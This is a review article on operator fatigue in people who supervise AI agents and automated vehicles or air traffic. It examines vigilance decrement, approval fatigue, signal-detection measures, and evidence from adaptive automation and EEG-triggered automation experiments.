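# Reducing operator fatigue in the supervision of AI agents: the evidence on adaptive automation, explanatory interfaces and workload management

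## Why people who supervise AI agents tire, and what would show that a remedy works

Operator fatigue is the decline in alertness, effort or performance that builds up in an operator, a person who supervises one or more automated systems and can step in. Time at the task, lost sleep and long runs of decisions all cause it. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, first in radar crews and later in pilots and air traffic controllers. It now occurs in offices too, because many employees supervise AI agents, which are software systems that carry out a task through their own sequence of actions, such as searching files or running programs.

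In a multi-agent deployment, one operator or team supervises several AI agents at the same time. For example, a programmer might start four coding agents at nine in the morning. One repairs a fault in a payment page, another writes tests, and two update old code. Every couple of minutes, an agent stops to request permission to delete a file or install a package. The programmer reads the request, tries to recall what that agent was doing, and approves or refuses. By eleven she has answered sixty requests, nearly all harmless, and she now approves most of them after reading only the first line. In the afternoon, the agents run for long stretches without a request. She watches the logs, but at half past three she misses a wrong command.

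### Workload, fatigue and vigilance

Researchers distinguish mental workload from fatigue. Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task demands at a given moment. It can double when two agents halt at once and drop again a minute later, whereas fatigue accumulates. A rested person can have a heavy mental workload without being fatigued. In *Investigating mental workload-induced changes in cortical oxygenation and frontal theta activity*, participants did a memory task twice at each of four levels of difficulty. Their fatigue ratings differed between the first and second round, but the workload measures did not.

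People monitoring for rare events miss more of them as the task goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace its study to 1943, when the British military commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators missed German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Some researchers think the decrement is partly a product of the laboratory, where someone else imposes the watch and a miss has no consequences. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear in automated driving and military surveillance, though they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did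 not fall with time.

Approval fatigue is newer and less well measured. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for users approving one agent request after another until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The programmer's first two hours fit that description. Unlike a radar operator, she did not have to spot the event, since each request appeared on her screen and required an answer, but she scrutinized the requests less as time went on. The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it is better evidence for the concept than for how quickly scrutiny declines.

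Fatigue from overload and fatigue from long, uneventful monitoring have different causes. According to overload theories, sustained demand uses up a limited mental resource, while underload theories attribute fatigue to monotony, which lets attention drift to other thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues link overload to "active fatigue" and underload to "passive fatigue". They describe one experiment in which performance declined at both low and high load but held steady at an intermediate load. Other studies have not always replicated this result.

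Passive fatigue may be more dangerous than active fatigue when something goes wrong. According to *Subjective Perceptions of Occupational Fatigue in Community Pharmacists*, Saxby and colleagues induced active fatigue in simulated drivers with gusts of wind and passive fatigue with full automation of the vehicle. Only passive fatigue reduced alertness and slowed braking and steering in an emergency. A remedy for overload can therefore make matters worse. *Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver’s Passive Task-Related Fatigue* reports that automating steering and speed relieves active fatigue, but a driver who must still monitor the road can become more passively fatigued and brake later. Similarly, removing nine in ten of the programmer's morning requests would relieve her overload but might make her mornings like her afternoons.

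### Three remedies and how they are supposed to work

Adaptive automation takes over tasks or hands them back according to the operator's state, performance or load. In a busy hour the software might settle routine requests itself, and in a quiet one it might return some of the work. This is meant to keep load in the middle range, so that neither kind of fatigue builds up as fast. The risk comes from the software taking over tasks. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation was associated with lower workload and better routine performance. It was also associated with poorer situation awareness (knowing what is happening in the supervised system and what is likely to happen next) and poorer performance when the automation failed. Adaptive systems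 are meant to keep the benefits while reducing these harms, and they depend on the software changing the allocation at the right time.

An explanatory interface, which vehicle researchers often call a transparency display, shows what an agent is doing, why, and with what expected result. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to keep in mind the agent's goal, plan, earlier actions and present state, and that current interfaces do little to help with this. If the display holds this information, each check should take less effort, and the operator should be less tired by the hundredth. She should also find it easier to regain situation awareness after looking away. But explanations take time to read, and an operator who has stopped reading requests may well stop reading explanations. The display could also help equally at every hour of the day, which would be useful but would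 not reduce fatigue.

Structured workload management means deliberate limits on how many agents or requests one person handles, for how long, and with what rest. Limiting exposure means less fatigue accumulates, and breaks allow recovery. Laboratory evidence that breaks help is old and fairly direct. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that in Mackworth's studies a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decrement, as could feedback on performance, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment they list, thirty-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation policies for people who oversee agents on similar grounds. Interruptions may not help programmers as much as they helped Mackworth's participants,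 because a programmer supervising several agents also has to recover her place in each unfinished task.

### What researchers measure

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and success. The score measures how demanding the task felt, which does not by itself show fatigue. A remedy that lowers the score may have made the job easier without changing how much the operator tires over a shift. It is also risky to assume that the scores are unrelated to fatigue. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* reports that NASA-TLX scores changed over a long session in which participants also grew more tired.

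Fatigue ratings are people's own reports of how tired they feel, usually given on a numbered scale or a line. In the same time-on-task experiment, the ratings rose during the work and fell after a break, as a fatigue measure should. They also seem to predict missed errors. Griffiths and colleagues had 204 students run a simulated air traffic sector with software that failed on six of thirty aircraft conflicts, and every three minutes the students rated their fatigue and workload from 1 to 10. For each point a student's fatigue was above their own average, they were 1.40 times less likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed. For workload the figure was 1.75. These findings are only associations, and they are unstable. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, and rising fatigue quickened the responses of participants who were not very tired overall.

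Detection is closer to what an employer cares about, and it needs two numbers. Suppose an operator reviews requests of which some are faulty. The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty requests that she stops, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound requests that she stops. To know *H*, researchers have to know where the faults are, which is why some of them insert planted errors. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the hit rate alone misleads: it can fall because the operator has become worse at telling faulty from sound, or because she now demands stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory separates the two. In its simplest form, sensitivity is

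*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and response bias, or the criterion, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Let the hit rate fall from 90% to 70% over a morning. If false alarms fall at the same time from 10% to 2%, *d′* stays at about 2.6 and *c* rises from 0 to about 0.8: the operator discriminates as well as ever and has simply become reluctant to object. If false alarms rise from 10% to 30% instead, *c* stays at 0 and *d′* drops to about 1.0. She can no longer tell the requests apart so well.

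Approval fatigue, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, could involve a loss of sensitivity or a shift in the response criterion, *c*. An operator who approves nearly everything will show a large shift in *c*, and she may not need rest. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of thirty studies that supports the idea that people start a watch by overestimating how common targets are, then respond less as they learn the true rate. An operator whose agents seldom err could make the same adjustment while fully alert. After decades of work, researchers still dispute how much of the vigilance decrement reflects lost sensitivity, partly because observers in many experiments give almost no false alarms. When the false-alarm rate, *F*, starts near zero, it has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity.

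Response times add information to detection rates because people often slow down before they fail. In vigilance tasks, slower and more variable responses are a standard sign of the decrement. Response times are harder to interpret in approval work. An operator who answers in two seconds rather than ten may have learned the job or may have stopped reading, and the only way to tell is to check the errors she lets through.

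Researchers can record physiological signals, such as brain activity from scalp electrodes (EEG), heart-rate variability, blinks and pupil size, without interrupting the operator. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* lists differences between the two kinds of fatigue, with slower blinks in active fatigue and reduced pupil dilation in passive fatigue. Griffiths and colleagues caution that such signals are not necessarily valid or reliable indicators of a person's mental state, so a change in one is stronger evidence of fatigue when performance changes too.

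### The decline-over-time test

A fatigue remedy must reduce the decline in performance over time, and a change can easily raise average performance without doing so. In an invented example, operators review agents' work for three hours, and researchers record the share of faults they catch at the start and at the end.

| Condition | Start | End | Average of the two | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
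| No aid | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Aid A | 95% | 75% | 85% | 20 points |
| Aid B | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 5 points |

Both aids raise the average, but only aid B reduces the decline, by 15 points. Aid A makes faults easier to see at any hour, yet its users still lose 20 points. An employer might sensibly buy aid A, but a vendor would be wrong to sell it as a cure for fatigue. The conclusion also holds when performance is measured by sensitivity instead of percentage points. If false alarms stay constant, sensitivity falls by about 0.76 without help, 0.97 with aid A and 0.25 with aid B.

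A smaller decline in detection over a shift is not enough to show that a remedy works. Operators using an aid might catch 72% of faults at the start and 70% at the end only because the aid made them worse from the start, so their initial detection rate must also be no lower than it is without the aid. False alarms need to be compared too, because an operator who objects to everything will catch every fault throughout the shift.

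A study can apply the test only if it measures performance at the right times. In Mackworth's clock test, observers' performance fell most in the first thirty minutes. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* reports that detection began to decline only at about forty minutes. A twenty-minute trial of that driving task would have found no fatigue to remedy, and a clock study that took its first reading after half an hour would have missed most of the drop. Practice can also hide a decline if people are still learning the task while they tire. The data needed to show a decline often exist but go unreported. Hemmerich and colleagues complain that many vigilance studies give only averages over the whole task.

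### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known figures on fatigue among people who oversee AI come from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) report the results in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* in *Harvard Business Review*. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the researchers asked respondents whether using or overseeing AI tools beyond their mental capacity had ever left them mentally fatigued. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes.

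A separate comparison looked at workers whose AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring and workers whose tools needed less. High oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% greater mental fatigue and 19% greater information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). Respondents who reported brain fry also scored 11% higher for minor errors and 39% higher for major ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*. Some press accounts instead described a 39% greater likelihood of a major error, which is a different claim. Both versions rely on errors that respondents remembered and admitted to, as nobody checked their work.

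The researchers distinguished fatigue from burnout. Workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, with no matching reduction in mental fatigue. Relief from dull work may therefore improve how people feel about their jobs without reducing the strain of oversight.

But the survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because each person reported both at the same time and there are other possible explanations. Demanding jobs may involve more AI oversight and also cause more exhaustion. People who are already exhausted may rate the same monitoring as heavier. Axios reports that the workers most at risk were early adopters whom colleagues saw as high performers, and they may have been overextended before they started using AI. The yes-or-no question also names AI as the cause, so it relies on respondents to judge what caused their fatigue. Employees reported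 less fatigue when managers made time for their questions about AI, but this may be because managers with time to spare also run calmer teams.

It is also unclear how far the oversight figures apply to agents. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and the example of low oversight is an agent that completes administrative tasks. Going by these examples, many of the high-oversight workers were checking drafts, and the programmer with four agents could count as either high or low oversight.

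The decline-over-time test cannot be applied here, because a single fatigue score per person measures how tired people are but not whether they catch fewer errors at four o'clock than at ten. Studies that follow the same people provide better evidence. Rogelberg mentions an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI tools increased workload and more burnout followed. That study shows the order of events, but only in one firm. BCG's next survey was larger but of the same kind as its previous one. Malinga (2026), in *AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands*, reports that it covered 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries and found that AI made work both more enjoyable and more mentally demanding. Mental demand is a form of workload, so this finding does not show whether those employees were more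 fatigued by the end of the day.

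## Adaptive automation for one operator and several unmanned vehicles

Armed forces want one operator to supervise several vehicles, so military researchers have used simulated drones and ground robots to test how changes in automation affect operators' performance. Many of these researchers favour adaptive automation, which *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* traces to W. B. Rouse's "adaptive aiding" of 1988. However, *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* refers to many studies of one person with one robot and only a few of one person with several.

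### The 2009 experiment

One of those few is *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009). Sixteen young adults each ran a series of five-minute reconnaissance missions on a computer, supervising an aircraft and a ground robot. In each mission, the aircraft found twenty possible targets, and operators had six seconds to open each one and label it enemy or unknown. The robot stopped seven times, at a place of interest or an obstacle, and waited for them to send it on or reroute it. Twenty call signs also came in by radio, and operators had to acknowledge their own within five seconds and ignore the rest. Four yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector, tested their situation awareness.

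Eight times per mission, an icon on the map also jumped two grid squares, and she had to press the space bar if she noticed. People often miss such changes when something else on the screen distracts them. In a preliminary experiment without automation, another sixteen participants noticed 35% of the jumps in ordinary conditions and 13% when the robot's status bar flashed at the same moment.

The researchers used the operator's detection of these jumps to decide whether to turn on the automation. After four jumps, about halfway through the mission, the software calculated the share the operator had detected. If it was below 50%, a target-recognition program took over labelling targets for the rest of the mission. In a second condition, with fixed automation, the program came on at the same point regardless of the operator's score. In a third condition, it never came on. Each participant completed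 all three conditions twice at each of two load levels, for a total of twelve missions.

| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes detected after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The fixed aid nearly doubled detection, and the adaptive aid added another 15 percentage points. (Parasuraman and colleagues report this second gain as 54% in their results and 34% in their discussion; their averages give about 35%.) Workload was also lower with the fixed aid and lowest with the adaptive aid, and operators with the adaptive aid answered their call signs faster than the others. Both aids improved situation awareness, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. The situation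 awareness measure is also fairly weak, because each operator answered only two questions per half-mission. Unaided operators scored 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing at yes-or-no questions, which suggests that they left many questions unanswered, perhaps because they were too busy rather than because they did not know the answers.

The comparison between the two aids matters most for adaptive automation, but it has a serious problem because the aids behaved almost identically. At high load, every participant scored below 50%, so the adaptive aid came on for all of them, at the same point as the fixed aid. At low load, it stayed off for three participants the first time and one the second. Operators therefore got the same help at the same time as with fixed automation in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the extra benefit to the system's sensitivity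 to individual differences, but it had almost no opportunity to adapt to those differences. They had also predicted a larger benefit at high load, which they did not find. The targeting of help probably did not produce the 15-point benefit, and with sixteen participants, chance is a plausible explanation.

De Visser and Parasuraman followed this up in 2011, in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming*, with two experiments that used a target recognizer known to make mistakes. In the first, the operator and recognizer together did better than either alone. In the second, help depended on how busy the mission was instead of on the operator's score. The advantage of this adaptive help was in participants' self-reports, which showed more trust, more self-confidence and less workload than with fixed automation or none.

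Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, raised a different doubt, that a change in automation might simply make operators more alert, whenever it happens. They compared a group whose automation changed in response to the operator's performance with a group whose automation changed at set times. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the first group's automation changed level more often. This null result does not show that the two methods are equal. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with a "yoked" design, in which each person in the second group gets exactly the changes that a partner in the first group triggered. If the partners still performed better, that would show that timing matters.

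These findings are not yet evidence about fatigue. Participants in the 2009 study rated their workload, not their tiredness, and a five-minute mission is too short for the vigilance decrement to develop. The session lasted about two hours, and the effects did not differ when participants repeated the conditions, but the repetition was designed to check for practice effects rather than fatigue.

### The control loop and its threshold

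An adaptive system has to measure something, compare it with a threshold, shift a task to the software and later shift it back, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Operator performance is easier to measure in a simulation than at work. The researchers had moved the icons themselves, so the software could record exactly what the operator missed. In a real mission or office, no such record exists unless someone plants test events. Griffiths and colleagues also point out that automation triggered by poor performance helps only after the operator has begun to fail. Some researchers therefore use brain or heart signals as the trigger instead.

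Four map changes are too few for the threshold to work reliably. An operator who would notice 60% of changes in the long run needs no help under the 50% rule. But if each change is an independent trial, she will notice fewer than two out of four about 18% of the time, and the aid will come on. An operator who would notice only 30% will catch two or more about 35% of the time and get no aid. Counting twenty changes reduces these errors to about 13% and 5%. But at eight changes per five-minute mission, that would take twelve and a half minutes, and the busy spell might be over by then.

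The level of the threshold matters as much. The operator struggles for a long time before help comes if it is too low, and if it is too high, the aid is nearly always on and the system hardly adapts, which is more or less what happened in 2009. Average detection in the preliminary experiment had ranged from 9% to 44% across conditions, so almost everyone was bound to fall below a 50% threshold. Using the same threshold for every operator may be a mistake in any case. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, cite work by Wilson and Russell in which automation fitted to the individual operator had more potential benefit than automation based on group averages.

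*Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011) compares a "liberal" system, which directed participants' attention wherever the task required it, with a "conservative" one, which did so only if it estimated that they were not already looking there. The researchers expected the conservative system to give the best performance, but overall the results did not confirm this. Highly competent participants, however, trusted a system more when it adapted its support to them.

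*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three experiments, each with forty people, on a simulation with several simultaneous tasks. Workload stayed raised for a while after a task moved between manual and automatic control, so a system that switches often to relieve workload could add to it.

Frequent switching is a risk once the software can also hand tasks back, which the 2009 system never did. Suppose it had checked again later and returned the labelling to anyone who detected more than 50% of changes. The average operator detected 57.8% with the adaptive aid on, so she would have lost the aid. The average without help was 22.6%, so she would soon have qualified for it again. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds, for instance switching help on below 40% and off only above 70%, or with a minimum time between switches.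 But a score achieved with help does not show how the operator would manage without it.

A more serious problem for treating fatigue is that a low detection score can reflect either overload or inattention. *Adaptive automation*, an article on automated driving, explains that an overloaded person needs the system to take over work, while an inattentive one may need it to hand work back. A performance trigger therefore needs other information, such as how many tasks are waiting, to tell the two states apart.

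### Automation for an operator who is already tired

In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) tested a longer watch, in which 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The researchers kept demands low, with about two events a minute, to bring on passive fatigue.

Two tasks had top priority. In one, students counted the green diamonds among about twenty symbols on an image. In the other, they checked whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones, and then authorized or refused a strike. In both tasks, the software recommended an answer, which the student had to confirm or change before time ran out. The recommendations were right 60% of the time for half the students and 86.7% of the time for the other half.

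By the end, the students' engagement with the task had dropped by 1.3 standard deviations on a questionnaire that contrasts energy and motivation with tiredness and apathy. Yet average workload was only about 36 out of 100, so an employer who tracked workload alone would have thought the job was easy and missed the fatigue.

Accuracy on the diamonds wavered in the first hour and mostly recovered in the second. Accuracy on the tanks declined, but later than laboratory research would predict. With the less reliable software, it held up for about 45 minutes and then worsened over the next hour, falling to about two standard deviations below its starting level by the seventh 15-minute period. With the more reliable software, its lowest point was about one standard deviation below the starting level.

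In the last fifteen minutes, accuracy returned to its starting level, although the students had not rested. They could see on the map that the drones were close to the end of their routes, and Wohleber and colleagues think this prompted a final burst of effort. If so, part of the earlier decline was a loss of motivation rather than of capacity. A decline-over-time test that compared only the first and last quarter-hours would have found no decline.

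Performance declined less with the more reliable software, which is the closest these experiments come to showing a way to reduce the effect of fatigue. But no group worked without automation. Wohleber and colleagues cite a review of twenty studies in which automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. Recommendations that were right only 60% of the time may therefore have made the students' decline steeper, in which case the difference between the groups doesn't show that the more reliable software helped. The researchers also scored the overall share of correct decisions, which does not separate lost sensitivity from a shift in the criterion.

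Their most surprising result was that the students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations on the tank task as time went on, even when the software was usually right. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by accepting more. Given the software's accuracy, the students relied on it too much at the start and too little by the end. One explanation in the paper is that judging a recommendation is itself a task, and tired people drop tasks. If so, an adaptive system that responds to fatigue by offering advice may offer it just when the operator has stopped reading it. A system that took over a task completely would avoid this, but that has a drawback discussed below. It is less clear how far the result applies to approval fatigue, where saying yes is the easy option, because changing the software's answer took the students no more clicks than confirming it.

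Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied fatigue from lost sleep instead, in people trained for the job. They analysed data from 36 active-duty service members who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats in four sessions, at 7 am, 6 pm and 12.30 am, and again at 7 am. In three sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, with some false alarms and some misses. Each participant did either the first or the second session without these cues. Participants accepted or rejected each circle, classified the object and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

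The participants' average sleepiness rating rose from 4 at the start to 8 before the last session, on a nine-point scale. They still found 78% of the main targets, compared with 79% when they were rested and had the cues. They also raised fewer false alarms and finished in about 73 minutes instead of 103.

The study cannot show whether the cues kept performance from declining with fatigue, because nobody did the task tired and without cues. The cues made no difference when participants were rested, and hit rates were 79.4% with cues and 78.7% without. Practice may have hidden some of the effect of fatigue, since the last session was everyone's fourth. Each set of images had only five main targets, so one miss lowered a person's score by 20 percentage points.

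Participants did get worse at judging their own performance. Smith and colleagues measured this with a score that is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen correct detection has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen false alarm. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ratings don't distinguish the two at all, and 1 means that they distinguish them perfectly. The score fell from 0.75 at baseline to 0.70 in the last session, because confidence in false alarms rose slightly while confidence in correct detections stayed the same. The fall is small, and the statistical evidence for it is moderate. But in the real job, confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or neutralize a threat, so a team can find as many threats as before and still respond to them less well.

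Participants also reported trusting the cues less as the night went on, though the software behaved the same way throughout. Unlike Wohleber's students, they used the cues about as well when tired as they had before, with no clear change in how often they rejected correct cues or accepted wrong ones.

A common alternative to triggers is to let operators decide when to hand work over. The company Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes "delegation interfaces" that let operators assign tasks to the automation when they choose. This avoids thresholds and unexpected switches, but it relies on operators to notice that they need help. Operators who have become worse at telling their good decisions from their bad ones may struggle to do that, although Smith and colleagues did not test this.

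### Recovery when the automation fails

Letting the software do the whole task when a tired operator stops reading advice is risky. In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation makes routine work easier but recovery from failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation depends on how much responsibility the software has and how far through the work it goes, from gathering information to analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out.

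Giving the operator less to do may explain both the benefit and the drawback of automation. Someone with little to do pays less attention to the automated task and so knows less about it when they suddenly have to take over again. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a study by Marquez and Cummings in which people did better on objective measures when software proposed the path than when they determined it themselves, but had significantly poorer situation awareness. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problem, especially if others still hold them responsible for the outcome. Most people who approve the work of AI agents are in this position.

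Griffiths and colleagues compared two degrees of automation in their air traffic experiment. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to judge whether they would come too close. Both versions missed the same six conflicts. Students with the highlighting resolved these missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Griffiths and colleagues note that some other studies have not found the effect.

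Advocates of adaptive automation reply that the trade-off applies to automation that stays on, and that operators who regularly get a task back will stay engaged with it. The best support comes from an older experiment, reported in Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while they did other tasks, and they were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some of them then did the engine task manually for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected more failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated.

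The drone experiments add little to this. Situation awareness rose with automation in the 2009 experiment, which seems to contradict the lumberjack effect. But the researchers analysed target identification only for the half of each mission before the software took over, so they have no measure of how well operators would have caught its errors or resumed the task. The software also never returned the task to the operator, and returning it is the step meant to protect the operator's ability to recover.

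A period of manual work can restore an operator's monitoring, but there is much less evidence that software needs to measure the operator to decide when that period should occur. In the 1996 experiment, monitoring improved both when everyone got the engine task back at a set time and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Ruff and colleagues also found no significant advantage in basing the timing on performance rather than a clock. An employer could therefore have software return some tasks to the operator at fixed times. This is simpler to build and easier for the operator to anticipate, and present evidence suggests it would be nearly as effective.

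## Automation triggered by the measured state of controllers and pilots

An air traffic controller who mostly watches software do the work makes few observable errors, so a trigger based on missed events has little data to use. Brain signals and eye movements can be measured even when the operator is doing nothing, and in principle they could reveal failing attention before it leads to a mistake. Two experiments in realistic air traffic control simulators used EEG in this way, one to give inattentive controllers more to do and the other to relieve overloaded ones.

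### Giving work back to an inattentive controller

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested a system called the Vigilance and Attention Controller on 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers. They designed it to counter the loss of attention, situation awareness and skill in people who only monitor automation. The controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport, with about a hundred aircraft in 45 minutes. Software issued nearly all the instructions, and the controllers were to step in only if two aircraft were in danger of coming too close.

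Each controller completed two such 45-minute scenarios in random order. In one, automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system checked the controller's EEG every five minutes. It lowered the level of automation if his vigilance had mostly been low and raised it again once he had recovered.

| Feature | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting aircraft into the sector | Automatic | By hand |
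| Conflict predicted within 60 seconds | Software resolves it | Software highlights the aircraft; controller resolves it |
| Aircraft off course or off schedule | Software corrects it | Software highlights the aircraft; controller corrects it |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at | No cue | Highlighted after flying 1.5 nautical miles unseen |
| Size of the sector | Standard | Larger |
| Questions about the traffic | None | Appear on the screen |

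EEG alone determined the level of automation. The eye tracker operated only when automation was low, and it identified aircraft the controller was neglecting (at 180 knots, an aircraft covers 1.5 nautical miles in 30 seconds). Some of the changes gave real work back to the controller, while the larger sector and the questions served only to keep him engaged.

Each controller first did a 15-minute run at high automation to calibrate the system to his own signs of low vigilance. The researchers told him that two questions about the traffic could come at any point, then asked both in the first five minutes, so that he would be alert at the start and relax afterwards. They labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance".

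An algorithm then compared the strength of his brain rhythms in the two periods. It used three frequency bands, from the slow theta rhythm through alpha to the faster beta, at 14 places on the scalp. It picked out the features that best separated the two periods and gave each one a weight. During the main scenarios, the software calculated

*y*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*t*) + *b*

where *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the strength of feature *i* at time *t*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. The algorithm chose the weights so that *y* would be close to 1 when the EEG resembled the alert period and close to 0 when it resembled the relaxed one. The average of *y* over 30 seconds was the vigilance score.

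The average score was 0.42 with fixed automation and 0.51 with the adaptive system, and the share of time classed as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. The score dropped by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes with fixed automation, and by 21.4% with the adaptive system. The decline-over-time test requires this kind of comparison, but Di Flumeri and colleagues had too few participants to analyse the difference statistically. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner with the adaptive system, but this difference only just reached significance (*p* = .045).

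These results do not show that the controllers would have caught more errors. The researchers say they could not measure performance because a controller has nothing to do under full automation, although they claim in the abstract that performance measures confirmed the results. They could have measured it by planting errors, such as a few conflicts that the software failed to resolve. In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004) had already used a similar task, in which every miss could be counted. Their participants watched for a green letter K that appeared once a minute for 40 minutes.

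The vigilance score is also a doubtful measure of success because the low-automation level resembled the calibration period that defined "high vigilance". During that period, someone asked the controller questions about the traffic, and at low automation, questions about the traffic appeared on his screen. The algorithm may therefore have detected the brain activity involved in answering questions or moving a mouse, which would raise the score even if he were no better at noticing a conflict.

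The other measures give little support. The researchers had planned to treat more eye fixations per second as a sign of vigilance. When they found fewer with the adaptive system (4.3 against 4.6), they argued instead that longer fixations meant more careful processing. Questionnaires showed no significant differences in mind-wandering or workload, though average workload rose from 38 to 43 out of 100, as one would expect from a system that gives people more to do. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a neurotechnology company, and had patented a method for estimating mental states.

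Even if the benefit is real, it might have come from periods of manual work regardless of when they occurred. The same doubt applies to automation triggered by performance. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that their 2019 experiment would have needed a third scenario, with the level of automation changing at random, to rule this out. They expect random changes to help too, but less. EEG researchers have made similar comparisons in simpler laboratory tasks.

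### Taking work away from an overloaded controller

Several of the same researchers had built the opposite system three years earlier, described in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016). They recruited 12 students finishing a three-year course at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. They calculated a workload score with the same kind of weighted sum, but calibrated it on three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The software sorted about 75% of the calibration data correctly.

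When a student's score rose above a personal threshold, the radar screen changed in four ways, though the student still made every decision. It hid aircraft that would not enter the sector and suppressed all but critical alarms. It also highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio and marked possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of a blinking colour.

Each student did one 15-minute scenario with these aids available and one without. Traffic was light for five minutes, built up for five and was heavy for the last five. The aids came on more often in heavy traffic, as intended. The EEG workload score rose significantly from light to heavy traffic only in the scenario without the aids. Students also responded faster with the aids, on an index that combined several kinds of action (*p* = .045). They rated their workload lower with the aids, but the difference was not significant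 (*p* = .068).

The response times make this stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the 2019 experiment offers. But Aricò and colleagues did not test a condition with the aids always on. A screen without irrelevant aircraft may be easier to use, in which case a permanent design change would work as well as triggering the aids by EEG. They did not measure fatigue, and fifteen minutes is a short time for it to develop. Heavy traffic also always came last, so any effect of time cannot be separated from the effect of load.

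The two systems suit different kinds of fatigue. Removing demands could slow the build-up of active fatigue, and restoring them could counter passive fatigue. A system that mistakes one kind for the other might hide aircraft and silence alarms for a controller who is already drifting off, or enlarge the sector of one who cannot keep up.

High workload could well be confused with falling vigilance in EEG recordings. Aricò and colleagues report that theta activity increases and alpha activity decreases as a task gets harder, while Di Flumeri and colleagues report that both increase as vigilance falls. A rise in theta could therefore mean either. Alpha should distinguish the two, but in a controller who is both busy and sleepy, as at the end of a night shift, workload would lower alpha while sleepiness would raise it. Neither experiment included anyone in that state.

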